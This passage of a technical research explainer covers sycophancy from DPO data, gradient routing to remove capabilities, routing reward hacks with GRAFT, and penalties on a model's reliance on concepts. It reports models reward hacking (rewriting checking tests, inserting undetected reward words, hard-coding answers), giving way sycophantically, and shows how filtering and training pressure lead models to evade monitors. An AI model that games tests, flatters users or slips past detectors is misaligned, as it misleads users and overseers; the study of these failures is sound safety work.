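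The DPO data were the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci. Only 4% contained more than one exchange with the user, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. A judge model labeled 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The data therefore appeared to discourage sycophancy. When Fel and colleagues had a judge look for sycophantic replies directly, it flagged less than 1% of the examples, and more of the flagged replies were rejected than preferred.

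Filtering by activation score also failed. Blank and colleagues repeated the method that had worked on OLMo 2 and removed up to 60,000 pairs without reducing sycophancy. Fel and colleagues built a different sycophancy vector, which steered the model more strongly, and removed 30,000 pairs. This reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. The tokens that most activated their vector looked much like those that activated random vectors, and an automatic labelling system described most of them as formatting or sentence boundaries. A vector that steers a behaviour can therefore be of little use for finding the data that teach it.

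Blank and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the data. About 75,000 pairs, or 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread thinly over a very large number of pairs.

The proposed cause is the way the pairs were made. In about half of them, one large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the researchers' test. To see why this could matter, write *p_C(y)* and *p_R(y)* for the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers give an answer *y*. If a pair contains answers *a* and *b*, the odds that *a* is the preferred one are

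*p_C(a) p_R(b)* : *p_C(b) p_R(a)*.

DPO assumes that the log of these odds equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, *r(a)* − *r(b)*. The reward that fits the data best is therefore

*r(y)* = log(*p_C(y)/p_R(y)*),

plus a constant for each prompt. Training then pushes the model towards everything the large model does more often than the small one. If a phrase appears in 6% of the large model's answers and 3% of the small model's, it earns a reward of log 2, even though no single pair looks suspicious.

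This derivation applies to prompts like those in the data, which contain almost no conversations where a user disputes a fact. The model must therefore be generalizing from other differences between the two writers, and nobody has identified which ones.

Several experiments support the explanation. Training only on the large-and-small pairs produced 35% sycophancy, and swapping their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, whereas ordinary training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the log of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. But larger writers also tended to be more sycophantic, so this correlation cannot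 fully separate the effect of the writers' sycophancy from other effects of their size.

The explanation suggests a remedy without filtering, which is to choose writers with similar levels of sycophancy. In the data for Tülu 3, another open model, a judge picked answers from a large pool of writers, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers with the same large and small models, sycophancy more than doubled.

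Other researchers have found signs of sycophancy in preference data, but the signs are mostly modest. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

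Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it, and that stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But the results agree with Blank and colleagues' findings on the benchmark closest to their test, where OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training and Tülu 3 became less sycophantic. The rise for OLMo 3 was much smaller, from 60.5% to 63.8%, but this benchmark used up to four increasingly forceful challenges, so the model often gave way even before DPO.

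Yang and colleagues also projected each training dataset onto a sycophancy direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the training stage that uses example answers. The researchers caution that a high projection does not prove a dataset causes sycophancy. The OLMo 3 case suggests that a low projection does not rule it out, because the difference between paired answers can have an effect that neither answer shows alone.

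Fel and colleagues tried to prevent the increase in other ways. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from the data overall, much as a lower learning rate would. Preventative steering did better, and so did penalizing the model's use of the sycophancy direction, a method covered in a later section.

### Fixed data and a model's own outputs

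Filtering a fixed dataset with a frozen model puts no optimization pressure on the detector, because every example's score is set before training begins. Applying the same filter again therefore removes nothing more.

If the model in training writes the texts, each round of filtering changes what it will write in the next. Training on the outputs that pass moves the model towards

*π_new(y|x)* ∝ *π(y|x)* × (probability that *y* passes).

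This has the same form as the formula for training on rewards, with the log of the pass probability as the reward. Repeated filtering therefore indirectly pressures the model to pass the detector, even if the detector's score never appears in the loss.

Suppose that 10% of the texts show an unwanted behaviour in form A, which the detector catches 90% of the time, and another 10% show it in form B, which the detector catches 10% of the time. The detector never flags the other 80%. The figures in the table hold if the model learns to reproduce the mixture of texts left after filtering.

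| Rounds of filtering | Form A | Form B | Share of unwanted texts the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 11% |

With a fixed dataset, the process stops at the second row, but it continues if a model trains on its own filtered outputs. Those outputs can include forms of what the detector is meant to catch that were not in the original data, and any form the detector misses will pass the filter. If the detector reads the activations of the model in training, those activations can also shift, as Wong and colleagues observed when they used a probe's output in the reward.

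The second row shows that even a single filtering pass over fixed data weakens monitoring. The detector recognizes each form as well as before, but the model has learned mostly from the examples the detector missed. A developer who audits the model with the same detector will catch 18% of the unwanted outputs instead of 50%. This is another reason for a held-out audit that uses a different tool from the filter.

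How much a model learns from the examples a filter misses depends on the trait. In Bhalla and colleagues' poisoning experiment, changing about 5% of the data was enough to teach all five traits, so a filter that misses a few per cent of a dataset could fail completely. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that when errors were rare, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this discarded more useful text. The loss affected large models less because they learned enough from what remained.

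A classifier's real mistakes are probably more harmful than random ones, because it tends to miss the same kind of text each time. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for text about medicine, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning the subject. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A more capable model might need even fewer missed examples to learn a skill, and their largest model was too small to test this. Gradient routing, designed to tolerate incomplete labels, keeps such examples in the data and controls which parts of the network learn from them.

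## How does gradient routing confine a behaviour to a part that can be removed?

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds structure into a network during training, so the developer knows beforehand which part to delete. Probes and concept directions, by contrast, depend on structure that the network has already learned.

### Masking the gradient

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss. To find how the loss changes with the output of a unit *v*, it adds up the effects through every unit *u* that receives this output. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a weight *α*, which can differ from one training example to the next. If *D(v)* is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to *v*, then

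*D(v)* = Σ *α(v, u)* × *D(u)* × ∂*u*/∂*v*.

The sum runs over all the units *u* that receive *v*'s output, and *D* is 1 for the loss itself. If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an *α* is 0, no gradient flows back along that connection for that example. In code, routing takes one line for an activation *a* and a mask *m*:

*x* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × detach(*a*).

*x* has the same value as *a* whatever the mask is, so the network's output does not change. But no gradient flows through detach(*a*), so the mask alone determines how much of the gradient reaches the unit.

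Suppose a network adds the outputs of two units with weights 2 and 1. For an input of 1, the output is 3. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training step would raise both weights by 0.2. To route this example to the second unit, the developer sets the mask to 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. The units still output 2 and 1, for a total of 3, but the mask blocks the gradient to the first weight. The routed step therefore raises only the second weight, from 1 to 1.2.

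If training continues until the output is 5, ordinary training ends with weights of 3 and 2, while routing ends with weights of 2 and 3. With the second unit deleted, the ordinary network outputs 3, so it keeps half of what it learned. The routed network outputs 2, which is what the first unit contributed before training.

Gradient routing lets a network fit the data fully through the part chosen for it, so there is less pressure during training to get around the mask. Projecting a concept out of the gradient instead blocks one way of fitting the data, which leaves the network to learn another.

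### Digits and California

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 and 5–9 to the other. To check the split, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the images from the 5–9 half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on the digits 5–9 but 0.32 on 0–4, for which it drew almost the same picture every time.

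The split also depended on penalizing the size of the 32 numbers, which discourages the network from encoding anything it doesn't need. When the researchers left out this penalty and gave each group of digits its own decoder, the second half could reconstruct 0–4 with an error of only 0.09. An autoencoder trained only on 5–9 did equally well on 0–4, presumably because digits are made of similar strokes. Part of a network can therefore support a behaviour it never trained on.

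Their next experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters. At layers 6 to 18, they blocked the gradient to all but one of the numbers in the model's running sum wherever the next word in the training text was "California". After training, the word most closely aligned with that number was "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. When they subtracted 30 from the number while the model generated text, four of the five samples they printed mentioned California.

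This tells the developer in advance where a concept direction will be. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a routed part could also serve as a monitor, because strong activity there would indicate that the model is using the capability.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability with a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. They aimed to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data.

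- **Expand.** They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
- **Route.** On words typical of tree stories, they reduced or even reversed the gradient for the original neurons in these layers, while the new neurons learned normally. Common words such as "the" trained the whole network as usual.
- **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then trained the model for a few steps on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

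When every tree story was labelled, filtering the data gave the most lasting removal. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, even after the researchers retrained both models on 64 tree stories. In a control model that went through the same steps without routing, deleting the new neurons had almost no effect. Routing raised the loss on other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. In the printed samples, the finished model sometimes dropped words from stories unrelated to trees.

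The damage was greater in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also contributed a lot to predicting general text.

They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Its loss was now 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the increase on biology, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

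### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the results with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the routed part that also help the network predict related, unlabelled examples. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

In the two-unit network, an unlabelled example updates both units. But if the second unit has already learned enough to bring the output to 5, no error is left for the first unit to learn from. If labelled and unlabelled examples alternate from the start, the first unit learns a third of what can be learned from the data. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, the part of the network that remains would have learned all of it from the unlabelled half.

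Absorption requires the routed part to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that has a separate block for each kind of data and runs only one block at a time. In DEMix, unlabelled tree stories went through the ordinary block, so that block learned about trees. Removing the tree block therefore failed to remove that knowledge whenever any labels were missing.

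In the two-unit example, both units learn equally fast from unlabelled data. If the routed part has already specialized, it might also receive larger updates than the rest, which would then learn even less. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues also changed the method to selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. The original mask acts on activations, so it also blocks the gradient from reaching earlier layers, and it protects only the weights that produce the masked activation. If another weight multiplied the first unit's output in the two-unit network, training could still change that weight. On some examples confidently labelled harmless, selective gradient masking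 also switches off the removable part, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and confined Spanish to a small part of each layer. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the rest, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish equally well. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

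The gradients partly supported the idea that the routed part takes over the learning. With the masks turned off, Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the removable part than in the rest of the network. But the rest of the network received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English text, so gradient size alone does not explain the low leakage. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because it has many words that never appear in English.

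A harder test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The labels applied to whole articles, so some biology remained in articles labelled as something else. At the same level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Training the masked model to a given level of general performance took about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training.

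Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave each sensitive subject its own removable module, so that one model could, for example, provide virology knowledge only to vetted users. Their main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity.

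With the modules removed, the model performed about as well on each subject as models trained on filtered data, even though the shared parameters had trained on about half of the labelled specialist batches. This is consistent with absorption, because the specialist module was active for each of those batches, but Roland and colleagues have not tested the mechanism directly. Filtering the data and then training LoRA adapters on the sensitive subjects worked about as well.

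Routing had a clear advantage when half of the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss on it. On the removed subjects, this share was 60% for routing and 85% for both filtering and LoRA. General language skill also lowers the loss on virology papers, so the 60% does not mean that most of the virology knowledge remained.

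The labels in this test were missing at random. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors and how to train such a model to follow instructions as open questions. They add that nobody has applied the method to Anthropic's production models.

### Relearning what was removed

A network may perform poorly on a subject after a deletion even if the remaining parts learned about it. The deletion may only have disrupted that knowledge, as the loss on ordinary web text in the 0.7-billion-parameter model suggests. If so, a little retraining should bring it back.

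Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on data that was half biology until each one matched a model that had never had biology removed.

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

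RMU scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. The RMU model recovered quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in its weights. The masked model relearned as slowly as the filtered ones, though some of that slowness could come from its weaker general ability. When the researchers compared it with a less fully trained filtered model of the same general ability, the two performed similarly in the later stages of retraining.

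Roland and colleagues used much less retraining, about half a million tokens. Routed and filtered models recovered little, while a model treated with another unlearning method recovered most of what it had lost. With far more data, even a filtered model would relearn part of the subject.

A filtered model is a useful standard here because it never trained on the removed examples. If a routed model relearns the subject as slowly as the filtered one, the rest of its network probably kept little from those examples. The comparison is less reliable when many labels are missing, because the filtered model then learns the subject from the unlabelled examples. A developer cannot train a perfectly filtered model without the missing labels. In the experiments with Spanish, the researchers had hidden the labels themselves, so they knew which examples a perfect filter would remove.

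### Routing reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a monitor's output can serve as the label. Cloud and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an agent on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent could end an episode on a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to choose the diamond. In most episodes, the training signal indicated only that the agent had reached one of the two, not which one. The agent could see which squares were supervised, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

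The agent had two expert networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. In supervised episodes, reaching a diamond trained only the diamond expert, and reaching a ghost trained only the ghost expert. Unsupervised episodes trained both experts. The reward was the same for diamonds and ghosts. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost expert.

With labels for only 1% of the squares, the remaining agent did better than the alternatives. With labels for 5%, it matched agents that other methods trained using six times as many labels. An agent that was simply punished for visiting supervised ghosts learned to avoid them and to visit unsupervised ghosts when they were closer than the diamond.

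Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) brought the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to a frozen model. The developer keeps one adapter and later removes the other. Both are active while the model attempts a task, and the monitor's verdict determines which of them is trained.

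| Monitor's verdict | Update to the kept adapter | Update to the removable adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged as a hack | None | Doubled |

The monitor's verdict does not change the reward. The doubling makes up for the missing update to the kept adapter. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a hidden reward. The researchers also trained the kept adapter alone on programming problems with no way to cheat.

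They used added neurons rather than LoRA adapters because the adapters were harder to separate. Two LoRA adapters add to the same weight matrix. If each could change that matrix freely, an unflagged attempt would give both the same gradient, so both would learn the same things.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a version of Countdown in which the model returns both its answer and the test that checks it. The monitor caught replacement tests that always pass but missed two other hacks: deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, and swapping in an easier problem. When flagged attempts lost reward, the model stopped using tests that always pass, but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts.

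With GRAFT, the complete model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts. Removing the adapter reduced the rate of hacks of any kind to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On problems where cheating was impossible, the model's success rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training. A version that updated both adapters on every attempt still hacked about 22% of the time after one was removed, so the routing accounted for most of the reduction.

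Absorption does not explain this result, because the model hardly ever tried the undetected hacks. It was already earning the full reward with the detectable hack, so it had little to gain from looking for others. A reward penalty makes the detectable hack less rewarding, which makes the remaining hacks more attractive.

In smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model, undetected hacks did occur during training, and in some cases they occurred throughout it. In one example, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to an answer about an object's colour, and the monitor missed only "indeed". When training penalized the hacks the monitor detected, the model used "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, both detected and undetected hacks almost disappeared once the adapter was removed.

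Ward and colleagues consider the evidence for absorption in these experiments weak, because the sizes of the gradients in the two adapters did not differ strongly. Another possible explanation, also used for inoculation, is that if the removable adapter already makes a hack likely, the kept adapter has less to learn from it.

The removable adapter had also learned to cheat in ways other than the one used in training. On other programming problems with a similar format, the complete Qwen model cheated in about 40% of attempts, compared with 12% for the original model and 10% after the adapter was removed. The complete model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, which had not been possible in training. But in four of five formats that differed more from the training tasks, the adapter had almost no effect on cheating, and removing it lowered ordinary performance by 3–7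 percentage points.

### When the labels come from a detector

In the pretraining experiments, the labels are attached to fixed texts, but in reinforcement learning the model's own behaviour affects which attempts the monitor flags. GRAFT gives the complete model no reward for evading the monitor. However, the developer releases only the kept adapter, which learns only from attempts the monitor doesn't flag.

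Suppose 60% of attempts are honest, 30% contain a hack that the monitor detects and 10% contain one that it misses. The kept adapter then trains on the 70% that the monitor doesn't flag, and a seventh of these contain hacks. The same selection occurs when a model trains on its own filtered outputs. The removable adapter can weaken the effect of this selection by making the missed hacks likely in advance, but only if what it learns from the detected hacks generalizes to the missed ones.

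The confinement does not always extend to hacks that the monitor misses. In one of the small environments, where the model adds numbers, the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor caught and which it missed. After the swap, the model hacked about 60% of the time even with the adapter removed. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, which the researchers attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks there.

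Random misses were less of a problem. When the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty did, though often with worse task performance. In these small environments, the monitor also directly affected the kept adapter, because a fifth of that adapter's training attempts came from the same task with a penalty for flagged hacks, rather than from separate problems without loopholes.

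All of the reinforcement learning experiments used simple text rules as monitors. A probe that reads the model during training could drift, sending more hacks to the kept adapter even though training doesn't reward a low probe score. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would prevent this.

Leaving the reward unchanged can also stop the model from learning the task. In one sorting exercise, the complete model came to hack on every prompt, even where hacking earned nothing, so training had no honest attempts to reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest sorting worth learning on more prompts.

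Ward and colleagues also tested whether any hacking remained after the removal. They trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of programming tasks. Half the transcripts contained hacks, and they labelled only a fifth of the hacks. After removing the adapter, they told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it cheated on none. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts each cheated on about 30%. Routing therefore seems to have weakened a tendency that the original model already had.

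This result comes from a single training run. Instructing a model to cheat is also a weaker test than retraining it, because it shows what the model tends to do but not how quickly it could relearn to cheat. Without the instruction, most methods, including a version of GRAFT without routing, led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so that comparison provides little evidence about routing.

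The Countdown experiment also shows why developers need a held-out audit. Ward and colleagues worked out which model a developer would choose using only the reward and the monitor's flags. Among the methods other than GRAFT, the developer would choose a model trained with a penalty, which looked free of hacking but hacked in 28% of its attempts.

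## What changes if training penalizes the use of a concept instead of its presence?

The résumé screener is allowed to represent an applicant's gender but must not base its score on it. A penalty on a gender probe would push the model to stop representing gender, and would only indirectly affect how much the score depends on gender.

Fel and colleagues penalize how much the screener's score depends on gender. They estimate how much the score would change if the gender part of an activation changed and everything else stayed the same. This estimate has to come from the screener's own computation, because a second model reading the résumé could identify the applicant's gender but not how the screener uses it. The loss therefore still contains an interpretability measure, as it does with a detector penalty, but it measures how much the screener uses the concept rather than whether the concept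 is present.

### The penalty

Suppose the developer splits the screener at one layer. The lower layers, called the encoder, turn a résumé into an activation *z*, and the upper layers, called the readout, turn *z* into a score *s(z)*. If *v* is the direction for gender, scaled to length 1, the training loss becomes

task loss + *λ* E[*ν*²],

where *λ* sets the penalty's strength and *ν* estimates how much the score depends on gender. Two simple choices for *ν* are

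- **Gradient:** *ν* = ∇*s(z)·v*
- **Gradient × input:** *ν* = (∇*s(z)·v*)(*z·v*)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves along *v*. Multiplying it by *z·v*, the amount of gender in the activation, estimates gender's contribution to this applicant's score. Squaring *ν* penalizes a preference for men and a preference for women equally.

If the readout is linear, *s(z) = w·z + b*, its gradient is *w* for every applicant. The two penalties are then

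(*w·v*)² and (*w·v*)² E[(*z·v*)²].

As long as activations vary along *v*, both are zero exactly when moving along *v* does not change the score (*w·v* = 0).

Suppose every experienced applicant in the training data is a man and every inexperienced one is a woman. The coordinates for experience and gender are then both 1 or both −1. If the target is also 1 or −1, the score *p* × experience + *q* × gender fits the data whenever *p* + *q* = 1. Ordinary training from zero gives both weights the same updates and ends at *p* = *q* = 0.5. Adding the penalty *λq*² to the loss leaves only one minimum, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, for any *λ* > 0. Fel and colleagues prove for linear readouts in general that the penalty selects a solution that ignores the penalized direction if one fits the task as well as any other solution.

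Neither concept ablation nor preventative steering does this in the linear case. With ablation, the original *q* takes effect again once the developer removes the projection, as in the two-layer network. Steering adds the same amount to every applicant's score, and the readout can cancel that amount by adjusting *b*, which leaves *p* and *q* as they would have been without steering.

Penalizing gradients is an older idea. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) penalized gradients with respect to a model's inputs in order to train it on ambiguous data. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) and *Concept Distillation* (2023) applied similar penalties to concept directions inside a network.

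Whether the penalty works can depend on which gradient it uses. Fel and colleagues point out that penalizing the gradient of the loss, instead of the score, fails in the linear case with squared error. The penalty then equals (*w·v*)² times the remaining error, so it vanishes for any model that fits the data perfectly, even one that relies only on gender. *Concept Distillation* also uses the gradient of the loss, but penalizes the cosine of its angle with the concept direction. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so this penalty does not fade as the error shrinks.

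### Birds without their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues also tested the penalties on the bird classifier using training images in which the background always matched the type of bird. When they trained every layer of DINOv2 and applied a penalty at the last one, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. A classifier could fit the labels using either the bird or the background, so the information needed to choose the bird came from the paired images that the researchers had used to find the background direction.

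The penalty worked less well when its direction stayed fixed. The readout stopped using the original direction, but the encoder began to represent the background along a new one, much as it does after a fixed projection. To track this change, the researchers recomputed the direction from the same paired images during training. With gradient × input and a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With refreshes every 500 or 5,000 steps, reliance on the background grew back between them, and accuracy temporarily dropped further after each one. A suitable interval therefore depends on how quickly the encoder moves the concept to a new direction, which depends on the learning rate.

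The penalties differed in what they did to the original probe. Its AUROC stayed near 1.0 with three of them:

- the gradient penalty
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered activations
- a noise penalty, which measures how the score changes when a random amount of the concept is added

The most accurate penalties reduced the original probe's performance to near chance. A refitted nonlinear probe also failed, so the background had not simply moved into a nonlinear code, as the unwanted feature did in the toy network with repeated projections. Fel and colleagues conclude that the encoder had erased the background. They argue that the readout could not have used any remaining trace because it had less capacity than the nonlinear probe.

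### Why the input factor can erase a concept

A small version of the résumé screener shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder encodes gender with strength *c*, so that *z·v* is *c* for men and −*c* for women, and the readout gives this coordinate the weight *q*. Gender then changes the score by *qc* for men and −*qc* for women.

| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | *q*² | *q*²*c*² |
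| Derivative with respect to the readout weight *q* | 2*q* | 2*qc*² |
| Derivative with respect to the encoder strength *c* | 0 | 2*q*²*c* |

If *q* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the gradient penalty's derivative is 2 for the readout and 0 for the encoder. For gradient × input, the derivatives are 0.5 and 1, so that penalty pushes the encoder twice as hard as the readout. Training can eliminate it by reducing either *q* or *c* to zero. If *q* reaches zero, the screener still represents gender but does not use it. If *c* reaches zero, a probe can no longer find gender along this direction.

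The same difference holds for a readout made of ReLU units. *z* affects the readout's gradient only by determining which units are on, so the gradient penalty sends almost no signal to the encoder.

A model can also lower the gradient penalty without reducing gender's effect on the score. If *q* falls from 1 to 0.1 while *c* grows from 0.5 to 5, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.01, but gender still shifts the score by 0.5. In the bird experiment, normalizing the last layer's activations limited how far *c* could grow.

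Fel and colleagues tested the role of the input factor by varying how much gradient flowed through *z·v*, from none to the full amount. With little or none, the background remained as readable as after ordinary training. Above a certain threshold, the original probe abruptly failed, and the threshold was lower when the penalty was stronger. A developer can therefore keep the input factor in the measure but detach it from the gradient, so that the penalty cannot directly erase the concept.

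Erasure also depends on which layer the penalty is applied to. At DINOv2's ninth block, the original probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 under every penalty, but worst-group accuracy was lower than at the last layer. It ranged from 85.9% with gradient × input to 93.8% with a shuffle penalty, which measures how the score changes when the amount of the concept in one image is replaced with the amount in another.

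All these penalties need the right direction for the concept. If a penalty sets *w·u* to zero for some other direction *u*, the readout can still use *v*. With DINOv2 frozen, the gradient × input penalty gave about 90% worst-group accuracy when the direction was a difference of means, but only about 80% when it came from a linear probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also calls an accurate concept direction crucial for this kind of penalty.

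### Chest drains in X-rays

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on a frozen medical image model, using 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. Penalizing reliance on a drain direction computed from labelled images closed most of the gap.

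The researchers then tried to find the shortcut without specifying it in advance. A language model looked at the image regions that most activated each of 120 SAE features and rated how likely each one was to be a misleading cue. The highest-rated features included drains, electrode leads and text at the image border. They used these features to sort other X-rays and computed several directions from the differences. Penalizing reliance on all of these directions matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases.

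The test was partly supervised. The researchers used drain labels to balance the set of X-rays that the features sorted, and they chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

Penalties can also depend on context. In an experiment on photographs of golf balls, researchers trained a readout to rely on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. They used SAE features to decide which rule applied. In photographs with a tee, covering the tee lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. In photographs without a tee, the readout relied on the ball.

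### Sycophancy without changing the data

Filtering the training pairs did little to stop DPO from making OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic. Fel and colleagues instead penalized how much the model's preference for one answer over the other depended on a sycophancy direction, which they computed from the model before DPO. Steering along this direction could move the share of answers the model changed after a challenge anywhere from 0% to 90%. The penalty applied to every pair, so nobody had to work out which pairs taught sycophancy.

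To check whether a method had simply made the model learn less, the researchers compared sycophancy with the final loss on the training pairs and with average accuracy on six benchmarks. A lower learning rate served as the baseline.

| Method used during DPO | Result on OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Much like a lower learning rate |
| Reward shaping | Much like a lower learning rate |
| Inoculation prompting | Much like a lower learning rate |
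| Noise and shuffle penalties | Also unsuccessful |
| Preventative steering | Less sycophancy with more of the gains kept |
| Gradient × input penalty | Sycophancy near its level before DPO, with almost all the gains kept |

The researchers repeated the gradient × input experiment on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B and found a similar trade-off. The best penalty strengths were within a factor of ten of each other, so a small search was enough to find them. The result for the 32B model is less certain because ordinary DPO had increased its sycophancy less.

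Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering and reward shaping fail because they need examples that visibly show the behaviour, whereas gradient × input and steering strongly change the direction of the gradient. This doesn't explain why the shuffle penalty failed, since it has the same solutions as gradient × input in the linear case and was the most accurate penalty at DINOv2's ninth block. A developer would therefore have to test several penalties on each new problem.

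The original sycophancy direction became a slightly less reliable detector, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931 in the one run where the researchers tracked it. A refitted linear probe stayed at 1.0 throughout. The test was easy because its replies came from ten stock sentences, five that gave in to the user and five that did not. A new probe only had to distinguish openings such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" from "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response". Its perfect score is weak evidence that a probe would recognize subtler agreement in the model's own words.

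The behavioural result is also narrow. Both the sycophancy direction and the behavioural test came from multiple-choice questions in which a user disputes the model's answer. The experiment does not show whether the model would flatter users less or stop confirming a wrong greatest common divisor.

To find where training had changed the model, the researchers copied weights from the penalized model into an ordinary DPO model. Copying five consecutive blocks at or just below the penalized layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Copying single blocks from above that layer reproduced none of the reduction. The penalty measures how the upper layers use the concept, but training lowered it mainly by changing what the lower layers write. This is possible because the penalty uses gradient × input, and the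 input factor sends a training signal to the lower layers.

### Is this training against a detector?

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimizes a model against an instrument used to observe it. But two instruments are involved, an estimate of the model's reliance on the concept and a probe for the concept's presence, and training puts different pressure on each.

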